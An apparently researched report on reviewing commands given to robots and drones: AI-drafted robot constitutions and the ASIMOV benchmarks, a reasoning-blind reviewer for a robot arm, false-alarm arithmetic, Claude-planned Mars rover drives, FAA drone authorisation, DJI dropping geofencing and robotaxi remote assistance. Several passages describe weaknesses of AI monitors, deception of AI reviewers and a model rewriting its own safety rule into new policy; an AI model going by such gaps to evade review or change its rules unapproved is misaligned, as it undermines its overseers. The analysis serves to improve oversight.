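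Many of the rules overlapped or conflicted. To build a constitution, the model checked them one at a time, discarded any with ethical problems, and kept the more important of any two that overlapped. For a constitution of 128 rules, it accepted about 6% of the candidates. It compared rules only in pairs, so it could miss a conflict that appears only when three rules apply together.

The model could also amend a rule by listing its ethical problems, rewriting it and repeating the process. One rule, from the play *R.U.R.*, banned violence against humans except in immediate self-defence. By the fifth rewrite, the rule barred the robot from defending itself if doing so posed any risk of harm to a human.

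The best reported agreement with human judgement was 95.8%. Three people had labelled 264 answers to 51 questions as desirable or undesirable, and the figure covers only the 189 answers on which they all agreed. Some of these were easy to judge, such as answers about whether a defence computer should launch a nuclear strike on major cities. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the disputed answers probably made the test easier.

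Without a constitution, the same model agreed with people 79.4% of the time. But it had to judge whether an answer was desirable, not whether it broke a rule, as a model with a constitution did. Sermanet and colleagues consider judging rule-breaking more straightforward, so the constitution may not account for the whole gain. One of the constitutions that reached 95.8% was an amended version of Asimov's Three Laws. The original laws reached 91.0%, matching people's judgments on nine fewer answers.

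### Who approves a rule that a model has rewritten?

The self-defence amendment introduced a new policy. The original rule allowed a robot to push away an attacker, but under the amended rule it might have to let the attacker destroy it. That may be the right policy for a kitchen robot, but someone with authority over the robot should decide whether to adopt it.

Sermanet and colleagues agree that "Humans have the final say". They intend their constitutions for research only, and want committees and experts to review any constitution before a robot uses it. They don't specify who would appoint the committees or whether the committees would have to approve each amendment.

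Reading a whole constitution would also be hard. The one with the best average score in the paper's main results has 128 rules, each with up to ten rounds of amendments, and runs to 309,457 characters, or roughly 50,000 words. Reading it would take more than three hours, not counting the time needed to compare the rules with one another.

A committee shouldn't rely on the agreement score instead, because a policy that does better in ordinary tests can do worse under stress. The amended Three Laws scored higher than the original laws in the ordinary test, but in a stress test that reversed the model's understanding of good and bad, they scored 45.0%, compared with 70.9% for the originals. Neither score shows whether the new policy suits a particular site.

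It would be safer to treat each amendment as a new rule. The person with the authority to write the original rule, who at the farm is the safety manager, would see both versions and any past commands whose outcome would have been different under the amendment. The old version would stay in force until she approved the change. She might still approve it too quickly, but she would be reviewing one change rather than a 50,000-word document.

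### ASIMOV and its successors

The ASIMOV benchmark, from Google DeepMind, covers ordinary dangers. Sermanet and colleagues built it partly from hospital injury reports and partly from pictures of robots and people doing everyday tasks. A model proposed a hazard to add to a picture, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it. The model then wrote instructions for the robot, and people voted on whether each instruction in a sample was undesirable.

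Whether a command is suitable often depends on the robot's job. Picking up a chainsaw may be suitable for a construction robot taking apart a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing a dining table. The model agreed with people 84.3% of the time when it used the best constitution. Automatic amendments raised one generated constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for every robot, because rules have to fit local laws and cultures. *CAPSafe* (2026), another benchmark for household robots, mostly reflects European and North American homes, and its designers warn against treating a good score as proof that a robot is ready for use. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google trained its robot-reasoning models on examples like those in ASIMOV, so a high score by those models may partly reflect that training.

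The next version, ASIMOV-2.0, added video and the physical limits of particular robots. In one task, the model must identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented an injury. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that models tended to do worse with images, video and actions than with text. This is a problem for remote review, which depends heavily on cameras. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, notes that small models running on the robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud. A company may therefore have to choose between a better model reached over a slow connection and a weaker one on the robot.

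Google DeepMind introduced the latest successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. According to Parada, it tests whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. A command reviewer needs much the same abilities. The launch announcements describe the benchmark but give no scores.

One of those announcements, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), reports that the new model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* objects that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For example, a model could pass every test even if it had no information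 that Craig's sheep were lambing.

More recent models still make many mistakes when a test demands more than a yes or no. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that unfold over time. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, made a completely correct decision in 56.1% of the first group and 61.5% of the second. A decision can be partly wrong without being dangerous, so these results don't mean the model would approve 40% of harmful commands. They suggest that the 95.8% from science fiction is a poor guide to performance in a real kitchen or farmyard.

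In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), the model family determined the minimum level of safety across 40 sessions with four models. The sample is small and most of the testing used text, but a company that replaced its reviewer's model would be wise to repeat its tests, even if the rules stayed the same. People can also deceive AI reviewers, and *From bits to atoms* (2026) warns that malicious instructions may pass from a planning model to a robot's physical controls.

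### A reviewer without the planner's account

A reviewer can also be misled by an unintentional error. Suppose the drone's planning software wrongly reports that the yard is clear and gravelled. A reviewer who reads this before looking at the picture may see gravel because she expects to.

In *Know Your Body*, Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in a system that controls a robot arm. A language model plans the movements. At important points, such as when the robot grasps an object or the planner reports that the task is finished, a separate call to a model checks the evidence. This reviewer receives fixed criteria, camera images, records of how the robot actually moved, and any unresolved evidence against success. It doesn't receive the planner's strategy or its account of what happened.

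The reviewer returns one of three results. "Pass" requires positive evidence that the robot has met every requirement under review. If the robot was supposed to write a digit, for example, the reviewer must find evidence of the writing, not just a record that the arm completed its movement. The result is "needs work" if something blocks the view, and "blocked" if the reviewer has no means of judging.

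Lou and colleagues call the arrangement "reasoning-blind rather than sensor-independent". The planner and reviewer may use the same cameras and the same underlying model, so if the planner mistakes wet concrete for dry, the reviewer may too. Withholding the planner's account may also deprive the reviewer of a fact that the pictures don't show, such as a message from the farmer that the concrete is wet. A designer could pass on the message as evidence while withholding the planner's conclusion.

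This reviewer can't authorise movement. A separate program checks each motion against fixed limits before the arm moves, while the reviewer mainly judges whether an action had the intended effect. To use such a reviewer for commands, a designer would have to run its check before the action, when there is less evidence to examine.

There is also no direct evidence that the separation helps. The full system completed 12 of 16 tasks, compared with 4 of 16 for a simpler system using the same model. But the full system also gave the planner detailed information about the robot's body, which could explain the whole difference. A direct test would show the planner's account to one group of reviewers but not another, and count how many planted mistakes each group caught.

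### Nine bad commands among 209

Even an accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alarms when bad commands are rare. Suppose a company's robots receive 10,000 commands, of which 10 are unsuitable. The reviewer catches 90% of the unsuitable ones and wrongly stops 2% of the rest:

unsuitable commands stopped = 10 × 0.90 = 9

suitable commands stopped = 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The reviewer stops about 209 commands and is right about 9 of them, or 4.3%. It also approves one unsuitable command.

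SafeGate's results looked much better because unsafe commands were so common in the test. Of the 106 safe or unsafe commands it stopped, 100 were unsafe and 6 were safe. Those 6 were 7.2% of the 83 safe commands in the test. At that rate, even if SafeGate caught all 10 unsuitable commands in the company's 10,000, it would stop about 732 commands, and only 1.4% of those stops would be right. Real commands may be easier to judge than the ones in the test, so this isn't a forecast. But it shows why a company can't predict how many false alarms to expect from a test in which half the commands are dangerous.

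Reducing false alarms makes a large difference, even if the reviewer still catches only nine of the ten:

| Suitable commands wrongly stopped | Total stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 209 | 4.3% |
| 0.2% | 29 | 31% |
| 0.02% | 11 | 82% |

If a person spends a minute on each of the 209 commands the software stops, she will need about three and a half hours, compared with 167 hours to read all 10,000. But about 200 of the 209 will be suitable, which encourages a habit of approving everything. If she refused only 13.6% of the bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did, she would stop about one of the nine. The company could instead have the software reject all 209 without asking anyone, but then the suitable commands would fail too, perhaps including the delivery of the calf's medicine.

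A deferral is easier to handle if it comes with a specific question. SafeGate records which rule caused each deferral and can ask for the missing fact, such as what is in a bottle. The reviewer has to answer that question, whereas she could approve or refuse a command with only a click. The company could also put the most serious hazards at the top of the queue, so that she sees them before she gets tired.

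Another option is to have a second AI model check the 209 commands before they reach her. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, she would have only about 12 commands to read, of which about 8 would be unsuitable. But a second reviewer that used the same model and the same pictures would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. This arrangement would also release any unsuitable command that the second reviewer missed.

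None of this helps find the unsuitable command that the first reviewer approved. It is one of 9,791 approvals, so a company that checked 100 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. To measure how often its reviewer approves unsuitable commands, the company would have to submit some deliberately, with the robots disconnected.

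## Command checks in spaceflight and drone airspace

Spacecraft engineers routinely test commands without moving the real robot. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the California centre that operates NASA's Perseverance rover, they run each drive on a simulated rover before sending the commands to Mars. Drone pilots who want to fly near an American airport need remote approval, but software can give it within seconds.

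### From a plan to a transmission

Spacecraft controllers usually send a sequence, a timed list of commands the spacecraft carries out on its own. Software first checks the sequence against the mission's flight rules, which are written limits on what controllers may command. One rule might forbid driving a rover with its arm extended. Engineers then simulate the whole sequence, because commands that are harmless separately can drain the battery when they run together. Specialists review the results, and named team members approve the sequence before anyone transmits it. The details vary by mission.

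Controllers have to check and approve commands before transmission because they can do very little afterwards. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to get there. In December 2025 the distance was 362 million kilometres and the delay about 20 minutes. On 10 December, Perseverance took two and a half hours to drive 246 metres. If its cameras had shown a hazard, the picture would have taken 20 minutes to reach Earth and an order to stop another 20, by which time the rover would have travelled about 65 metres.

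### The loss of Phobos 1

The Soviet Union launched the probe Phobos 1 towards Mars in July 1988 and lost contact with it about two months later. Controllers had sent a faulty command sequence, reportedly with a single character missing, which switched off the thrusters that kept the probe's solar panels facing the sun. Its batteries then ran down. By the usual account, a ground computer was supposed to check the sequence first, but it was out of order and someone transmitted the commands anyway.

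The story of the missing check is less certain than the loss itself. If it is true, better flight rules wouldn't have saved the probe, because nobody applied the existing ones. The controllers needed a rule for what to do when the checking computer was broken. Fatmi's policy engine rejects a command in that situation, and a probe months from its destination could probably have waited for a repair. But such a rule works only if the transmitter also rejects unchecked commands, because otherwise anyone in a hurry can bypass the check.

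### Two drives planned by an AI model

For 28 years, people planned the routes of NASA's Mars rovers by marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts following new instructions. In December 2025, JPL had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, plan two of Perseverance's drives.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned the route. Engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude studied pictures taken from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised the route. It then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had developed for earlier Mars rovers. According to NASA JPL, Claude also used data on the slope of the ground and identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples.

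JPL's engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the Perseverance rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. The simulation predicted the rover's positions, checked for hazards, and tested whether the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. The engineers also reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

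In one of the changes, the rover drivers divided a stretch of Claude's route more finely because pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude hadn't seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did in 2009 when an earlier one, Spirit, was following a route that people had planned. The human review was useful here because the drivers had evidence that Claude lacked, whereas Lou and colleagues' reviewer of a robot arm could share its planner's cameras.

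NASA JPL and Anthropic differ on how much people contributed to the route. NASA JPL says the AI made a safe route "without the input of human route planners", using the same imagery and data as those planners. Anthropic says people changed the route based on pictures the model didn't have. Both accounts can be true if NASA means only the first draft. Neither identifies who gave the final approval.

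The engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route. The company that makes Claude published this estimate, and two successful drives are too few to show that Claude's routes are as safe as those of human planners. If the team used the saved time to drive more often without adding reviewers, the reviewers would have more routes to check and less time for each.

### How LAANC approves a drone flight

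The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, can't give every drone flight this much attention. In its 2026 forecast of new kinds of aircraft, it estimates that Americans had between 1.55 and 1.59 million active recreational drones in 2025. Pilots need permission before flying a small drone in the controlled airspace around an airport, and most apply through the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC).

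Suppose a surveyor wants to fly a drone at 150 feet (46 metres) near an airport on Tuesday morning to photograph a roof. She enters her contact details and the place, date, time and altitude of the flight in an app. The app belongs to a private company that the FAA has approved as a supplier. The FAA's *UAS Data Exchange (LAANC)* lists twelve suppliers that serve the public, and LAANC covers 726 airports.

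Software checks her request against a map that divides the airspace around the airport into squares, each with its own ceiling. The FAA's local air traffic facilities set these ceilings, which might be zero beside a runway and 400 feet farther away. The software also looks for temporary restrictions, such as one around a wildfire, and other closed airspace. If the ceiling over the roof is 200 feet and no restriction or closure applies, LAANC approves the flight and sends a copy of the authorisation to the airport's air traffic manager.

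If the surveyor wants to fly at 300 feet, a person has to decide. The FAA's *Chapter 12. National Programs*, part of an order to its staff, sets out the procedure:

- Only pilots flying under Part 107, the rules for commercial and other non-recreational drones, can ask LAANC for permission to exceed a ceiling. They can apply up to 90 days ahead and attach a safety justification.
- The air traffic manager can only approve or deny the request, and may choose a reason for a denial from a prepared list.
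- If the manager doesn't respond, the request expires three hours before the planned start.
- After a denial, the pilot has to submit a new request.

The manager can't defer the decision and ask a question, because the order forbids air traffic facilities to discuss these requests directly with pilots. If the surveyor forgot to mention that a colleague would be watching for aircraft, her request may be denied and she may have to guess why. The rule saves the manager time but loses some of the benefit of human review.

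The manager can also withdraw an authorisation, but LAANC cancels it only after the pilot acknowledges the message. Air traffic staff may telephone if time is short. A surveyor who doesn't notice her phone could therefore keep flying under a valid authorisation while a rescue helicopter approached.

LAANC also has no direct control over the drone. In Storr's patent, a robot can't move without a clearance code, but LAANC's approval goes to the surveyor, who could fly at 300 feet after promising to stay below 150. The service doesn't check the weather, so she has to judge the wind herself.

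### What speed buys

The FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, a filing about the paperwork it requires from drone pilots, lists 561,351 Part 107 applications through LAANC in fiscal year 2025. That is about 1,500 a day and 18.7% more than the year before. The filing also lists 39,929 applications through DroneZone, an older website where staff review each one by hand, and 204,392 from recreational pilots across both systems. These figures probably count requests rather than people, because the filing compares them with forecasts of annual responses, although it calls them "respondents".

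LAANC answers a routine request within seconds. Its total also includes requests that a manager has to decide, so it can't show how many approvals were automatic. Those manual requests rose by 25.3% in a year, faster than the total, partly because the FAA moved work from DroneZone to LAANC.

Automation is needed to prevent long waits as well as to save on staff. If an employee spent ten minutes on each of the 561,351 requests, the work would take about 94,000 hours a year, or roughly 47 people working full time, which a national regulator could manage. But the surveyor would have to wait for an employee to reach her request, and she would wait much longer on a sunny Saturday, when more people want to fly.

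Delay can also weaken safety if people stop asking for permission. In a notice quoted by Rupprecht Law, the FAA argued that faster decisions would encourage pilots to obey the rule and reduce distractions for tower controllers. It expected far fewer unauthorised flights. This is plausible, because a pilot who can get an answer in seconds has little reason to skip the request. But the growth in applications doesn't prove it, since unauthorised flights could have increased too.

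### A no-fly zone that nobody could look up

Regulators sometimes write rules that software can't apply, which makes instant approval impossible. In January 2026, the FAA banned drones within 3,000 feet horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of the Department of Homeland Security's facilities and "mobile assets", which included unmarked cars. Rob Levine, a photojournalist in Minneapolis, challenged the ban in court because pilots couldn't check in advance where those cars were.

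The rule gave exact distances, but neither a pilot nor a policy engine could calculate the distance to a car whose position was secret. Storr's moving exclusion zones avoid this problem because the protected person carries a transmitter. The FAA withdrew the ban and issued an advisory without penalties, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Journalist's lawsuit prompts FAA to abandon no fly zone near DHS vehicles* (2026). The committee's lawyers represented Levine, so this is one side's account of why the agency withdrew the ban.

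### Flight authorisation in Europe

The European Union's system, U-space, also relies on approved service providers, but it checks for conflicts between drones. Under a 2021 regulation, member states can designate airspace where each drone flight needs an authorisation. A provider checks each planned flight against airspace restrictions and flights already authorised. If two flights would occupy the same space at the same time, the provider normally authorises the one requested first, although emergency flights have priority.

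The data sources the FAA names for LAANC don't include other drones' flight plans. Two surveyors could apparently receive permission to photograph the same roof at the same time, and would have to watch out for each other. That may be acceptable when both pilots can see their drones, but it is a poor arrangement for delivery drones that nobody is watching.

U-space also requires the operator to activate an authorisation just before take-off. The provider can then respond to any restriction imposed since the approval, such as a closure for an air ambulance. But the system applies only in airspace that a member state has designated for it, so a drone over a European farm may not need this authorisation.

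### DJI stops blocking flights

Until recently, many American drone pilots also needed approval from their drone's manufacturer. DJI, the Chinese firm that leads the market for small drones, introduced geofencing in 2013. The drone compared its satellite position with a stored map and would not enter a restricted zone, such as the area around an airport. DJI kept extending the system. Fortune (2015) reported a mandatory update for drones in the United States and Europe, and plans to add temporary restrictions around events such as sports matches.

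A pilot with a good reason to enter a restricted zone had to ask DJI to unlock it. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a page for emergency services in Colorado, includes a template letter for agencies to send to the company on their letterhead. DJI wrote the rules, built the check that enforced them and kept the power to override it, though no regulator had asked it to.

On 13 January 2025, DJI gave up this power in the United States. It replaced its own map with FAA data and turned the restricted zones into "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot receives an alert but can continue flying. DJI (2025) described the change as returning control to operators, who bear final responsibility under the regulators' principles. It also argued that Remote ID, which makes drones broadcast their identity and position, now made it easier for authorities to enforce the rules.

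DJI's most practical reason was that two reviewers could disagree. A pilot might get instant approval through LAANC but still have to wait for DJI's staff to review an application by hand. DJI acknowledges that this delayed commercial operators and emergency services. DJI's map of the airspace around airports also differed from the FAA's. benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA* describes the same problem in Europe, where some drones wouldn't take off in places that DJI had marked as restricted but that were outside any official zone.

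These were real faults, but DJI could have fixed them without removing the block. It could have adopted the FAA's map and unlocked the drone automatically whenever LAANC issued an authorisation. DJI's claim that geofencing was always "educational", and never meant for enforcement, is also hard to accept, because the system stopped drones from entering some areas instead of only warning their pilots.

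Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said geofencing was never going to stop a bad actor (DroneXL, 2025), and he is probably right, since a determined pilot could find a way around it. But geofencing was mainly meant to prevent accidents, and DJI's own announcement describes it as a way to keep people from entering restricted airspace unintentionally. A careless pilot can dismiss a warning as easily as Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

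Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, made a similar objection. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to safety, and that the change could have an enormous effect on pilots who know little about airspace. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) adds that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones weighing less than 250 grams, so it doesn't cover some of the drones that lost geofencing. According to Commercial UAV News, Remote ID is unlikely to make enforcement much easier even for heavier drones, because some of the technology is limited and many owners of older models probably don't comply.

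Days before the change, a small DJI drone damaged an aircraft that was fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. Moore points out in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the aircraft's path appears to have stayed outside the temporary restrictions around the fires, so a geofence based on those restrictions might not have stopped the drone.

Neither side gave figures. DJI reported no evidence of increased risk in Europe, where it had begun the same change a year earlier, but didn't explain how anyone had looked for it. The United Kingdom, Belgium, Germany and France were among the first to change, in January 2024, followed by Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg in June and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. Because the dates differ, a researcher could test for increased risk by checking whether drone sightings near airports rose in each group after its change. Differences in how countries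 record sightings would complicate the comparison, but it would still be better evidence than either side's assurance.

### Rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight

The drone carrying the calf's medicine would be far out of its dispatcher's sight for most of the trip. In the United States, an operator has needed a case-by-case waiver or exemption from the FAA to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry trade body AUVSI, calls this a "patchwork" that made it hard to expand.

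In August 2025, the FAA proposed standing rules for these flights, called Part 108. The rules would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), including cargo, and flying at up to 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). The FAA would approve an operator once against general standards, so the operator would no longer have to argue for an exemption each time.

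The proposal was still not final more than a year later. The government had missed a deadline of 1 February 2026 set by an executive order. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing the final version since 10 July, and that the law required the FAA to issue it by 7 December. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, attributed part of the delay to concern about locking the industry into one technology and said the final rule would closely resemble the public proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026).

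Under Part 107, the remote pilot in command is directly responsible for a flight. The proposed rules would also move the main responsibility to the organisation that operates the drones, which would have to appoint an operations supervisor. This suits a company whose software flies dozens of drones at once, because no single pilot makes the decisions. A companion set of rules, Part 146, would have the FAA certify companies that provide automated data services to drone operators, so the regulator would check some of the software that helps keep drones apart.

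The most disputed part of the FAA's proposed drone rule is who gives way. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, explains that a drone would normally have priority over a crewed aircraft that wasn't broadcasting its position. The crewed aircraft would keep priority in busy airspace around major airports, during take-off and landing at any airport or heliport, and over the most densely populated areas. A drone can more easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position, but the pilot of a small plane without a transmitter may not see a drone in time to give way. Some commenters objected that a rule that changes from place to place would confuse people.

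### One rover or a million drones

Slow review makes sense for Perseverance because nobody can repair the rover, and losing it to a bad command would be much worse than a day's delay. Most small drones are easy to replace, but their price is a poor guide to how carefully someone should review their flights, because even a cheap drone can hit an airliner if it is in the wrong place. Drone flights get quicker review than the rover's commands, even though drones can endanger other people.

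LAANC's automated approval still relies on expert judgement. Air traffic staff decide how high a drone can safely fly in each square, and the software applies their decision to every later request. One careful decision can serve thousands of flights because runways don't move. JPL's engineers can't reuse their work in this way because each drive crosses new ground, so a whole team plans and checks the movements of one rover.

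Another difference is that JPL approves the actual commands, while LAANC approves a pilot's stated plan. Outsiders can't send the rover other commands, but since January 2025 most DJI drones no longer stop a pilot from departing from the approved plan. A record of half a million authorisations shows what pilots asked to do, so investigators would still need flight data to find out where the drones went.

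A delivery company could combine the two methods by having software approve landings at sites its staff had already inspected and send each new site to a person. The hard part would be deciding how long an inspection remains valid, because a farmyard changes far more often than a runway.

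## Remote staff behind robotaxis and household robots

Streets change even faster than farmyards, and no earlier inspection can prepare a robotaxi for a failed traffic light, a van blocking a lane or a police officer waving cars through a red light. Companies that run driverless vehicles therefore keep remote assistance staff on duty, but insist that the vehicle still makes the decisions. In January 2026, remote staff gave a wrong answer to a question from a driverless car in Texas, which then illegally passed a school bus.

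### What seven companies told a senator

On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven companies questions about their remote staff. One of them, Aurora, runs driverless trucks, and most of the others carry passengers. The replies are dated between 17 February and 26 March. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and executives at the other six companies sent their own letters. Markey's office asked follow-up questions and reported its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

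Remote staff at all seven companies may advise a vehicle. The table shows what else the companies said in the letters or in later correspondence with Markey's staff. These are company statements, not an inspector's findings.

| Company | Can remote staff move the vehicle? | Where they work | Driving licence | One-way latency (milliseconds) | Missing from the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not given | Frequency of help, staff numbers |
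| May Mobility | No | Michigan | US | 100–140, at worst 500 | Frequency, incidents, internal rules |
| Motional | No | Nevada | US, except for a few staff with disabilities | 300 to staff, 80 back | Frequency, staff numbers |
| Nuro | No | US, cities not given | US | 200 | Frequency, staff numbers |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | US, held for at least 3 years | Not given | Frequency, incidents, internal rules |
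| Waymo | Only a 2 mph prompt, unused outside training | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Frequency, incidents, internal rules |
| Zoox | No | US, cities not given | US | At worst 333 | Frequency, staff numbers |

Remote staff at Motional and May Mobility can do work very close to command review. When a Motional vehicle meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends remote staff a description of the scene and a proposed plan. An agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The vehicle then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it detects no danger. May Mobility's agents can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior".

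None of the companies would say how often their staff help. In its letter, Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests reveals little because the software resolves most of its questions before an agent replies. According to Futurism, Missy Cummings, who studied simulated drones with Mitchell, said the companies keep quiet because the figures would show how limited their systems are.

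Waymo is right that a high number of requests isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a cautious vehicle may send more requests than a reckless one. But without the number, outsiders can't tell whether a company has enough staff. Markey also asked how often human input changed a vehicle's plan, which would have been more informative, but got no figure for that either. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. These are shares, so the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

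The letters give more detail about working conditions. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, by day or night. May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional also measures how long its agents take to resolve a request. Companies have good reason to want fast answers when a vehicle is blocking a lane, but an agent scored partly on speed has less reason to look at a picture twice. Anthropic's testers had already shown that people readily approve requests they should refuse.

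Markey's staff were particularly concerned about latency. They cited research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Waymo's connection to the Philippines is a tenth of a second slower than its connection within the United States, which matters little because an agent spends seconds studying the scene. Delay matters much more in remote driving, but Tesla, the only company whose staff may drive a vehicle in ordinary service, gave no latency figure.

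### Advice at Waymo, control at Tesla

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a shared pool of agents who don't monitor particular vehicles. When a vehicle sends a request, an available agent answers it and then returns to the pool. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. For others, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle.

Remote staff also deal with the aftermath of collisions. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road. She reported minor injuries. An agent in Michigan phoned the emergency services and later gave the vehicle directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo doesn't expect its agents to prevent collisions, because the vehicle has to brake long before anyone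 could reply.

Waymo says its vehicles can reject an agent's advice. Its letter gives the example of a vehicle that waited before taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter the vehicle's path. Waymo also says it checks before each software release that the system works as designed, but it doesn't report how many unsafe suggestions the vehicles refused in those checks.

The principle of "advice, not control" has one partial exception. If a vehicle has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained US-based agent can prompt it to creep off the road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

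Tesla gives its remote staff more power. According to Tesla's letter, they can advise a vehicle, change its path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, and restart its systems. If everything else fails and the vehicle's software grants access, they can drive it at up to 10 mph (16 kilometres an hour). According to one passage, staff can take control at 2 mph or less, but according to another, they can start only when the vehicle is stationary.

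Tesla calls remote driving a rare last resort that lets the company move a badly placed vehicle without waiting for someone to reach it. This is an advantage because a Waymo that rejects every suggestion may block the road until a field worker arrives.

If video takes 300 milliseconds to reach a Tesla operator and the command to brake takes another 300 to return, a car going 10 mph travels 2.7 metres before it receives the command, even if the operator reacts instantly. Tesla limits speed and acceleration, and checks the connection before accepting commands. Its letter doesn't make clear whether the car would brake by itself for a pedestrian while a remote operator was driving.

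Remote control also creates a target for hackers. Interiano argues that neither Aurora's staff nor an intruder can drive its trucks remotely, because the trucks don't accept remote steering, braking or acceleration. An intruder could still send bad advice, which the truck would have to detect and reject.

### The question about a school bus

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, hinged signs that swing out from the side of the bus, were extended. Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

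The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, pieced together what happened next from video. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary sequence:

1. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
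3. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo, and the other five apparently had human drivers. But the Waymo had already stopped when it sent the question to a human, and it made the mistake of passing the bus only afterward.

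The NTSB doesn't explain the agent's answer. The question may have contributed, because it asked two things at once. Someone who thought the vehicle was an ordinary bus would answer "No", and so would someone who recognised a school bus but missed its lights. The agent may also have had a poor view or been influenced by the cars driving past. Two separate questions would have been clearer. Each could also have had an "I can't tell" option, which would have kept the Waymo where it was if the agent chose it.

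Markey's staff ask whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether latency meant the agent saw an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo staff with only Philippine licences work in the Philippines. Waymo's usual delay within the United States is about 150 milliseconds, although the connection could have been unusually slow that morning. The case is therefore weak evidence against using staff abroad, though that practice raises separate legal questions.

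It isn't certain that the answer caused the Waymo to move, either. Waymo's software had caused a very similar problem the previous autumn. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, states that vehicles that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again too early. The software had calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and gave more weight to clearing the way than to staying stopped. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

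The timing strongly suggests that the Waymo started moving again because of the agent's "No". But the NTSB has so far reported only the order of events and is still determining the probable cause. Markey's staff say the vehicle passed the bus after relying on incorrect information from the agent.

### Whether the vehicle kept the decision

The remote staff in Michigan did not steer the Waymo or press its accelerator. The vehicle's software still made the decision in a limited sense, because by Waymo's account it could have rejected their answer and kept the car where it was.

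But when a vehicle requests a fact from remote staff because its software is uncertain, it has little basis for rejecting their reply. Waymo's example was easier because the sensors could detect the cyclist about to enter the vehicle's path. On East Oltorf Street, however, the lane ahead may have been clear. Drivers have to stop for school buses because a child might run out from behind one, and a sensor may not detect the child in time.

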